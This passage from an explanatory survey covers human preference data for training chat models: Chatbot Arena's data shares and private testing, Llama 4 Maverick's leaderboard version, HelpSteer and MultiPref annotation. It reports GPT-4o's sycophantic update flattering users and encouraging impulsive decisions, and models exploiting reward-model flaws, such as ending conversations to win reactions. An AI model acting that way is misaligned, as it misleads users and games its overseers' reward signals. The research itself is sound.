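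The researchers then gave each copy the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark built from demanding questions that people had asked on Arena. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
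| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The ArenaHard win rate rose by 112%, and most of the improvement came from raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 30%. Singh and colleagues call this a conservative estimate, because they didn't tune the training and large companies probably have much more Arena data.

Arena replied that the experiment is not evidence of a 112% gain on the site itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. This is a fair objection to the size of the claimed gain. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a benchmark can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one trained on similar prompts, especially if the AI judge's choices differ from the voters'.

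The gain on ArenaHard is too large to be chance, since each win rate has a margin of error of only about 4 points. It is weaker evidence that the votes helped, because the method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The improvement may have come from Arena's prompts or the answers paired with them. MMLU is also a narrow test of whether the gains carry over to other tasks. Chat data is unlikely to teach a model more facts, and MMLU scores fell and then partly recovered. Tests of writing, long documents or practical work would have been more informative.

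Repeated prompts could account for some of the gain. Among 197,217 conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's.

### Who gets the data

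Singh and colleagues estimated how much data each company received between January 2024 and March 2025 from the number of battles its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, or 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit labs. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Each battle sends the same prompt to two models, so these shares don't measure exclusive access.

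Arena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight ones such as Llama and Gemma, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The paper's open-weight and open-source shares add up to 38.6%, so most of the dispute is over which models count as open. None of these figures shows how much of the data any company used for training.

Companies with popular models collect more data because Arena shows those models more often. At the extremes, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Companies also collect more data by entering more models. When Cohere went from one test version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

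A company can also benefit from votes without any training, by testing several models privately and releasing the one that voters like best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and 10 from Google. They argued that this inflates scores, because the winning version scores highest partly by luck. Their paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

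Arena replied that the simulation's numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated that lucky votes add about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. Arena also said that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024.

Two real tests by Cohere were inconclusive. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so luck could explain much of either difference. New votes remove the advantage of luck but not a real difference in how much people like two versions, so a company with many versions can still select for what voters like.

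Whether this is a problem depends on what the ranking is for. Arena argues that it is good to help companies find the version people prefer. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) distinguishes training on the test set from training on the test task. The first means learning the exact questions in advance, and the second means practising the kind of work the test measures. Practising can make a model better, but the comparison becomes unfair if some developers get far more practice than others. He therefore proposes that Arena release all its data. Singh and colleagues instead recommend limiting the number of private versions and banning developers from withdrawing scores.

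### Which reward models please voters

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models with reward models and then let people vote on the results, to find out which quick tests of a reward model predict whether it will produce a model that people like. They used a test set of 16,038 Arena votes from 6,120 people on pairs of answers by 20 models, as well as mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers.

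The researchers used each of nine existing reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Arena, and each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, the answer it scored highest became the chosen answer, and another drawn at random according to rank became the rejected answer. The researchers then used DPO to train one copy on each reward model's pairs. They put the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models on Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes.

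The best copy scored 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the starting model, a 38-point gap that means winning about 55% of battles between the two. Five of the nine copies improved on the starting model. The other four scored slightly below it, but within the margin of error. One of these four used by far the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters. An unmodified Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 1,228, ahead of all nine.

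The best predictor of success was accuracy, meaning how often the reward model preferred the same answer as the voter. It worked better than any measure based on correct answers. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models barely predicted the result, probably because DPO training here used answers from a single model, and knowing that GPT-4 usually beats a weaker model doesn't help in choosing between two answers by Llama.

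Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the result better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where its reward model judges badly. RewardBench, an established test of reward models, correlated negatively with the votes.

All these correlations come from only nine reward models and one starting model. With so few reward models, a measured correlation of 0.80 could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to exploit a reward model's flaws, so a different measure might work better for it.

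Part of what the successful reward models learned seems to be style. When Frick and colleagues used scores with style control, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while the measures based on correct answers predicted as well as before. Length was a poor guide to correctness on their test problems. Given one right and one wrong answer by the same model, a crude baseline that favours longer answers chose the right one 46% of the time on average and only 31% of the time on coding problems.

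### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1,417 on Arena, but attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one released for download.

After users questioned the result, the site published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. It said in a statement of 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The experimental version had ranked second. With style control it fell only to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, so length and formatting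 probably explain only part of the difference between the two versions.

These ranks show how far tuning for human preference can move a model on the leaderboard, but not whether Meta trained the experimental version on Arena votes. Meta's announcement describes supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO for Llama 4 without mentioning Arena data. Meta could have tuned the model on comparisons from its own annotators, or used Arena only to choose among its 27 private versions.

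Arena has since tightened its rules. A developer who wants a score for a model before its public release must now confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the public one. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, days after finishing the rollout on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users excessively. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

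OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

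The added reward and the sycophantic behaviour are both documented, but the link between them is OpenAI's early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no test that removed only the thumbs reward. Thumbs ratings also differ from Arena votes because a user rates a single answer, with no alternative beside it, and often knows which company's product they are using.

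Before release, users who tried the update in a small trial appeared to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company had no specific test for sycophancy then, and a trial that measures users' approval is unlikely to reveal that a model has become too good at winning it.

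*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives cleaner evidence of what such a reward does. The study trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction, then used that model to train two versions of a chat model, one with moderate weight on the reward and one with heavy weight. It randomly assigned real users to one of these versions or the original. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the heavy weight. The gains were largest in role-play, companionship and relationship support.

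The heavily weighted version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to react warmly to a goodbye. Anthropic saw the same problem in its early experiments, where models learned to exploit flaws in their reward model. Because users were assigned at random, the training must have caused the extra reactions, but these don't show whether people got better help.

### Do votes reward agreement?

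Two studies from late 2026 suggest that people's votes are at most part of the reason models learn to flatter, although it was natural to suspect votes after the GPT-4o episode.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined whether people tend to vote for answers that agree with them. They selected conversations in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged whether the claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit support). In an earlier check, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

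| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

When two Arena answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Much of this is harmless, since a model should agree with a user who is right. But the gap between more and less agreeable answers on Arena was larger when users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people (23.4 points) than when they made valid factual claims (14.2 points). For the same kind of invalid claims, the gap was 3.4 points in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The gap on Arena also grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas in HH it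 shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

People who ask Arena whether they were right to cut off a friend thus seem to favour the answer that takes their side. The size of the effect is less certain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for any category with more than 100 pairs, and a category with just over 100 would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The more agreeable answers may also have been longer, warmer or better written, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, just as LMSYS's regression doesn't isolate the effect of length.

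A small gap in the votes could still have a large effect if training amplified it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, therefore measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published the intermediate versions. They used separate benchmarks to test whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

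Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The models' sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise was in Tülu 3's tendency to echo opinions, from 84.8% to 92.0%. However, preference training reduced Tülu 3's tendency to abandon correct answers from 50.9% to 45.1%.

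These results suggest that preference training isn't always the main source of sycophancy. It could still be the main source in GPT-4o, which had a different training process and a reward taken directly from its users. Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on the effects of earlier votes, because its example answers often come from existing chat models. If those models learned to please people through preference training, a new model can learn to do the same by imitating them.

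## HelpSteer: several trained annotators rating several qualities

Arena lets its visitors decide what makes an answer good, whereas the chip company NVIDIA gave annotators pages of definitions when it built HelpSteer2. NVIDIA hired the annotators through a contractor, had several of them rate each answer on five scales, and threw away about half of the ratings. The finished set is small, with 10,681 prompts and two answers to each, but Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) reported in *HelpSteer2* that a reward model trained on it came first on RewardBench.

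NVIDIA also wanted a dataset that businesses could use freely. Several AI companies forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models, so any firm that trains on preference data labelled by GPT-4 takes a legal risk.

### Prompts, answers and annotators

Over 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. The rest are NVIDIA's own and cover business tasks such as summarising documents. The researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with text from an NVIDIA model for licensing reasons. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics, drew equally from each, and gave extra weight to the most complex requests, so the mix, unlike Arena's, doesn't reflect what people ask most often. They also removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, because they didn't expect their annotators to be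 able to judge the answers.

About 86% of the answers came from three generations of NVIDIA's models, 8% from the open model Mixtral, and 6% from people. The two answers to a prompt always came from different sources.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied about 1,000 annotators, all in the United States. Three annotators rated each answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated it. Each annotator rated both answers to a prompt one after the other, so that the scores would reflect the difference between the answers. The first HelpSteer set, from 2023, had only one annotator per answer.

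### Five scales

Each scale runs from 0 to 4:

| Quality | What a 4 means | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final set | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Does everything the user wanted | 0.465 | 0.791 | – |
| Correctness | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Clear and free of contradictions | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
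| Complexity | Reads like the work of an expert | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | Very long for what the prompt asks | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

The agreement figure is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators' ratings) / (the same average if ratings were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences between ratings are squared, a gap of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 1. Coherence has a low kappa partly because nearly every answer was coherent (the average rating was 3.64). When ratings vary so little, even random pairs of ratings are close together, so a few real disagreements lower the kappa.

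Annotators hardly distinguished helpfulness from correctness, so two of the five scales measure almost the same thing. Their helpfulness ratings were almost unrelated to verbosity, whereas length clearly affected Arena's votes. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the annotation guidelines probably account for some of the contrast. In one worked example, the question is whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and an equally correct full sentence gets 3, so annotators who prefer full sentences learn to mark them down.

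Under the guidelines, annotators should also score an answer that declines for lack of internet access higher than one that makes up facts. Anthropic's workers often went against a similar instruction, but HelpSteer2's annotators had worked examples to follow, and reviewers checked their ratings.

### Discarding ratings

Early trials had convinced the researchers that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. They feared that noisy ratings would make it harder for a reward model to learn what earns a high score. In conference slides, Wang, Dong and colleagues give the example of an answer that four people rate 0 and a fifth rates 4. The plain average is 0.8, but they keep only the three ratings that agree most, which average 0.

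The researchers dropped a prompt and both its answers if the three closest helpfulness ratings of either answer differed by more than 2 points, as with 1, 2 and 4. This removed about 10% of the samples. They describe the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise, and acknowledge that annotators can also differ because of personal taste. Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation, and removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA in effect paid for about twice as many ratings as it kept.

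Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection, and to 0.791 after disputed samples were removed. According to the slides, the first rise came from work with Scale AI on how annotators interpreted the guidelines. But according to the paper, changes in the same period also included selecting the three closest ratings and removing unreliable annotators, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from annotators understanding the task better.

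### From five ratings to one reward

A regression reward model learns to predict the average of the remaining ratings. Unlike the reward models described earlier, it outputs five numbers, one for each quality. Training reduces the squared difference between each number and the average rating for that quality.

A regression model's 4 for helpfulness means the same on every prompt, so developers can use the model to discard every training example that scores below 3, for instance. Bradley-Terry scores can't be compared across prompts because training fixes only the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

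Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the developers multiply each predicted rating by a weight and add up the results. For the version built on Llama 3 70B, Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the best results on RewardBench:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

Suppose that a user asks whether it is safe to freeze cooked rice. The short answer is yes, if you cool it quickly first. The long answer adds storage times, reheating advice and a few remarks that nobody needed. With these made-up ratings, the weight on verbosity decides which answer wins:

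| Quality | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Verbosity | −0.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| **Reward without verbosity** | | 6.77 | **7.35** |
| **Reward with verbosity** | | **6.45** | 6.15 |

The order flips at a weight of about −0.26, even though the ratings stay the same. The researchers used a benchmark to guide their choice of how much brevity should count against correctness, and never asked the annotators. For training language models, they used a different balance that kept the first three weights and left out complexity and verbosity. Under that formula, the long answer wins 6.58 to 6.22. Separate ratings let a developer who wants shorter answers change one weight without collecting new data.

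On RewardBench, Llama 3 70B trained on HelpSteer2 chose the better answer 88.8% of the time. The same model scored 79.1% when trained on OpenAssistant's data, 73.9% on Anthropic's HH and 66.1% on the first HelpSteer. The improvement over the first HelpSteer can't all be credited to having several annotators, because the prompts and the models that wrote the answers changed too.

The advantage disappears on an optional part of RewardBench that draws on older preference collections, including Anthropic's. The HelpSteer2 model scored 66.5% there, against 66.7% for the OpenAssistant model and 68.8% for the HH model. The researchers left this part out of the overall score because it favours models trained on the matching collections and probably contains labelling errors. Those are good reasons to exclude it, but the result also fits the finding by Frick and colleagues that high RewardBench scores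 were not associated with winning votes on Arena. A model can learn a careful standard of quality from trained annotators without getting better at predicting what other people will choose.

### Ratings against pairwise choices

HelpSteer2's annotators also compared the two answers to each prompt directly. NVIDIA released these comparisons in October 2024, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used them to test whether ratings or comparisons make better training data. Earlier datasets couldn't settle this because none had both good ratings and good comparisons for the same answers.

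Annotators could call either answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which gives a score from −3 to 3 with no zero. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences. They also wrote a short reason for each choice. The researchers again kept the three closest judgements, averaged them and rounded the result. The result could still be 0, as when scores of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33. The researchers dropped these pairs, 22% of the total, from training because they considered a result near zero too uncertain to learn from. After they also removed pairs with widely spread scores, 7,118 pairs were left.

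The comparisons agreed closely with the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference score and the difference in helpfulness. They also captured distinctions that the ratings missed, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of data, all starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct:

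| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Comparisons with written reasons | 88.1 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". With 2,985 test questions, each score has a margin of error of about a point, so the best ratings model and the best comparisons model are effectively tied. The researchers concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including the strength of preferences. Combining the two kinds of data worked best, and a further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1.

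Helpfulness ratings alone did at least as well as ratings of all five qualities. The other four scales are useful for adjusting and explaining a reward, but this result gives no evidence that they make it more accurate.

Training on written reasons seemed to hurt performance. Models did better (90.0) when they only had to name the winner than when they had to write out a comparison first. The experiment tested only one way to use written reasons, with fewer than 7,000 training pairs, and the researchers warn that more structured explanations might give a different result.

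Reinforcement learning with the best of these reward models raised a language model's ArenaHard score from 55.7 to 85.0. The model's answers in another test also became 27% longer. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text was useful, because the model also did much better on a benchmark that corrects for length. An AI judge scored both benchmarks.

### HelpSteer3: specialists and more languages

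HelpSteer3, released in 2025, adds the material that HelpSteer2 left out. In Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the team describes 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 models, judged on the same scale from −3 to 3:

| Part | Pairs | Requirement for annotators | Agreement after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist background | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
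| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. But NVIDIA recruited them for their skills, and the mix of countries varies widely between the parts of the dataset. In the general part, 85% of annotators were in the United States, Britain or Canada. Over a third of the annotators for code came from India or Egypt. The multilingual part covers 13 languages, and 30% of it is in Chinese.

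The team trained one reward model on the three English parts and another on the multilingual part. The multilingual model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, up from a previous best of 70.1%, and the English model scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, up from a previous best of 64.3%. A model trained on all four parts scored lower than the multilingual model on RM-Bench (78.5%) and lower than both models on JudgeBench (68.9%).

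RM-Bench tests the two models on the same right and wrong answers in short and long versions. When both answers were short, each model chose the right one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%. Despite the annotators' training and guidelines, the English model evidently learned from its data to prefer long answers. Yet reinforcement learning with the English model gave better results on the usual tests. It raised Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 87.0 on ArenaHard, while the multilingual model raised it only to 69.8. ArenaHard's AI judge may also favor long answers, so these scores don't settle which reward model is better.

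The instructions also affected the results for code. They told annotators to consider whether code had enough comments and followed a style guide, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained on these judgements alone did poorly on the coding sections of both benchmarks (65.5% and 54.8%). Wang and colleagues suggest this is because those sections test only whether code is correct. Comments and consistent style matter to people who maintain software, so the data may suit training models to write maintainable code even if it is a poor fit for these benchmarks.

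Annotators in the three English parts, who worked through Scale AI, mostly chose "better". In the multilingual part, managed by the translation company Translated, judgements clustered around the middle. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts, which come from ShareGPT, were easier. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI's annotators also made HelpSteer2's comparisons, which cluster around the middle too, and the code prompts also come from ShareGPT but drew strong verdicts.

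### What the filtering hides

High agreement after filtering is weaker evidence than it seems, because keeping only the closest judgements raises agreement by itself. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always pick the same answer, so the three closest votes would agree perfectly. The effect is smaller in HelpSteer, because its scales have more than two options and many pairs had only three annotators, but it still raises agreement. For HelpSteer2's comparisons, kappa was 0.489 before filtering. Keeping the closest three judgements and dropping disputed pairs raised it to 0.843, and removing the near-ties raised it to 0.878.

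The procedure can also make divided ratings look unanimous. If five people rate an answer 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, the three closest ratings are all 4. The answer then gets the highest possible score with no recorded disagreement, even though two of the five thought it was poor.

Some discarded ratings are wrong, and the designers have a strong case for removing those. A sample on the dataset's page, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, includes written feedback on a JavaScript program that must reverse the order of the words in a text of up to 20 words. One annotator complains that the program neither reverses the words nor enforces the limit, but it does both. Anyone can check this mistake because the annotator gave a written reason. Ratings alone can't show whether a dissenter misread the code or wanted something different from it.

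HelpSteer2 first appeared with only average scores, and NVIDIA added the individual ratings later, as Xu and colleagues note. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), some of whom had built HelpSteer2, then released individual ratings for about 12,000 pairs, including those that the original filter had removed. Outside researchers could not have studied the removed disagreements without this second release. Annotators favoured opposite answers in 24% of the released pairs, and the paper traces most of these disagreements to taste or unclear prompts rather than mistakes.

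HelpSteer3 included individual judgements and reasons from the start, but only from the three annotators who agreed most. The fields that NVIDIA lists don't include annotators' countries or ID numbers, so researchers can't follow one person's judgements across prompts.

The guidelines for HelpSteer3 also told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and anything that asked for unsafe content, even for a novel. One of the examples of a request for advice is a person asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. HelpSteer3 was therefore designed to contain no judgements on these requests, though people may well disagree more about how a model should handle them than about most of what remains.

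## MultiPref: experts and crowdworkers judging the same pairs

MultiPref keeps disagreements between annotators, whereas NVIDIA filtered them out of HelpSteer2. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had four people judge each of 10,461 pairs of answers, and researchers can download every judgement with an annotator ID. Two are ordinary crowdworkers, and the other two, whom the dataset calls experts, have a relevant graduate degree.

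Most of the 5,323 prompts come from real users, through Anthropic's HH, ShareGPT and Chatbot Arena. Six models wrote the answers, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama. For each pair, an annotator picks the better answer or declares a tie, and marks any preference as slight or clear. The annotator then compares the answers separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gives reasons. These separate comparisons can help explain disagreements. If two people both find answer A more truthful and answer B more helpful, but only one of them prefers A overall, they disagree because they weigh truthfulness and helpfulness differently.

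*ResponseRank* reports 227 annotators, while *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports 189. With 227 annotators, each person made an average of 184 judgements, which is enough to look for habits in one person's choices. Chatbot Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per visitor.

### How often annotators agree

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement among MultiPref's annotators at 0.268, using the same weighted kappa as NVIDIA. They got 0.389 for HelpSteer2 after restoring the ratings that NVIDIA had removed. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that MultiPref's two experts disagree on 50.1% of pairs, apparently counting a tie as a third verdict. To tell whether expertise makes people agree more, we would also need the disagreement rates between two crowdworkers and between an expert and a crowdworker.

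Only two experts judged each pair, so there is no majority when they disagree, and a single expert verdict requires a tie-breaking rule for half the dataset. The choice of rule can matter because the votes favour the second answer (B) over the first (A) by 1.78 to 1. *Whose Gold?* found that resolving ties in favour of A sharply reduced the correlation between experts' and crowdworkers' rankings of models, to 0.467, while resolving them in favour of B did not.

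On pairs where both experts agree and both crowdworkers agree, the two groups rank the six models in the same order. This is weak evidence that the groups are interchangeable, because their rankings of six models can match even if they disagree about many individual pairs.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues count a pair as divergent when annotators favour opposite answers and at least one of them has a clear preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are divergent. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer has at least one annotator who clearly prefers it. Zhang and colleagues inferred the HelpSteer2 preferences from helpfulness ratings, treating a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a clear one.

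The gap between 39% and 24% is partly due to the number of judges, since most HelpSteer2 answers had only three. If each person has an 80% chance of preferring answer A, a group of three will be split on 48% of pairs and a group of four on 59%.

To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with agreement (kappa) of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

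| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
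| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting physical punishment for pets or listing "acceptable" kinds | 16% | 0% |
| Ability | Declining to solve a garbled sum or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Helping or refusing to design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two different objections to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
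| Errors | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Disputes over safety and over how to refuse appear only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data.

The researchers conclude that error explains less than a quarter of the disagreement. But they inferred the causes by reading the answers, and a difference in length doesn't prove that an annotator chose for that reason. They also sampled only disputed pairs. Many undisputed pairs probably differ in length too, so without comparing the two groups it is hard to tell how often length causes a dispute. MultiPref's written reasons could help check the labels.

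### How reward models score disputed pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers very different scores when people agree on which is better, and similar scores when they don't. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset.

On HelpSteer2, a regression model trained on pooled ratings gave the two answers in a pair scores that differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most saw a tie. The average gap was 1.22 for disputed pairs, about halfway between, and 1.34 for those where annotators clearly preferred opposite answers.

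The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify disputed pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority verdicts scored 0.458, and one trained on every individual vote scored 0.438.

Part of the problem is that a single score has to represent two different situations. Two equally dull answers deserve a small gap, but so do two answers that each delight half the annotators and annoy the rest. The researchers therefore trained a model that predicts an average reward and a spread for each answer. For two answers A and B, the difference in reward then follows a normal curve with

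mean = average A − average B

variance = (spread A)² + (spread B)² − 2 × r × (spread A) × (spread B)

Here r represents people's tendency to judge similar answers alike. During training, the researchers set it from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and a larger one as a clear preference for A. For B, the limits are the same but negative. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted share of each judgment is close to its share of the annotators' votes.

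For example, suppose the average difference is 0.5 in A's favour. If the combined spread is also 0.5, about 95% of people should see a tie or slightly prefer A, and almost nobody should clearly prefer either answer. If the combined spread is 2, about 31% should clearly prefer A and 16% should clearly prefer B, but a single score gap would be the same in both cases.

| Model | MultiPref: predicts votes | MultiPref: detects disputes | HelpSteer2: predicts votes | HelpSteer2: detects disputes |
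|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Full distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new model predicts individual votes about as well as the Bradley-Terry models and is better at detecting disputes. It is still a weak detector. Its score of 0.615 means it ranks a pair people agree on as more divisive than a disputed one almost 40% of the time. A developer could use it to choose pairs for further human review, but removing every pair it flags would also discard many on which people agree.

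### How AI judges handle disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues argue that an AI judge should declare a tie when people are likely to disagree. They gave a language model ArenaHard's judging instructions and recorded how often it named a winner:

| Annotators' verdict | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreement on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disputed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
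| Disputed, with clear preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

A judge can be right to name a winner on a disputed pair, because a 3–1 vote can count as disputed and a judge meant to predict the majority's choice should pick one answer. The kinds of answer it prefers are more worrying. On disputed pairs from the harmlessness prompts, answers that complied beat refusals 68% of the time and lost 18% of the time. When both answers were refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help beat those that did not 77% of the time. Refusals that simply stated that the model couldn't comply won only 22% of the time.

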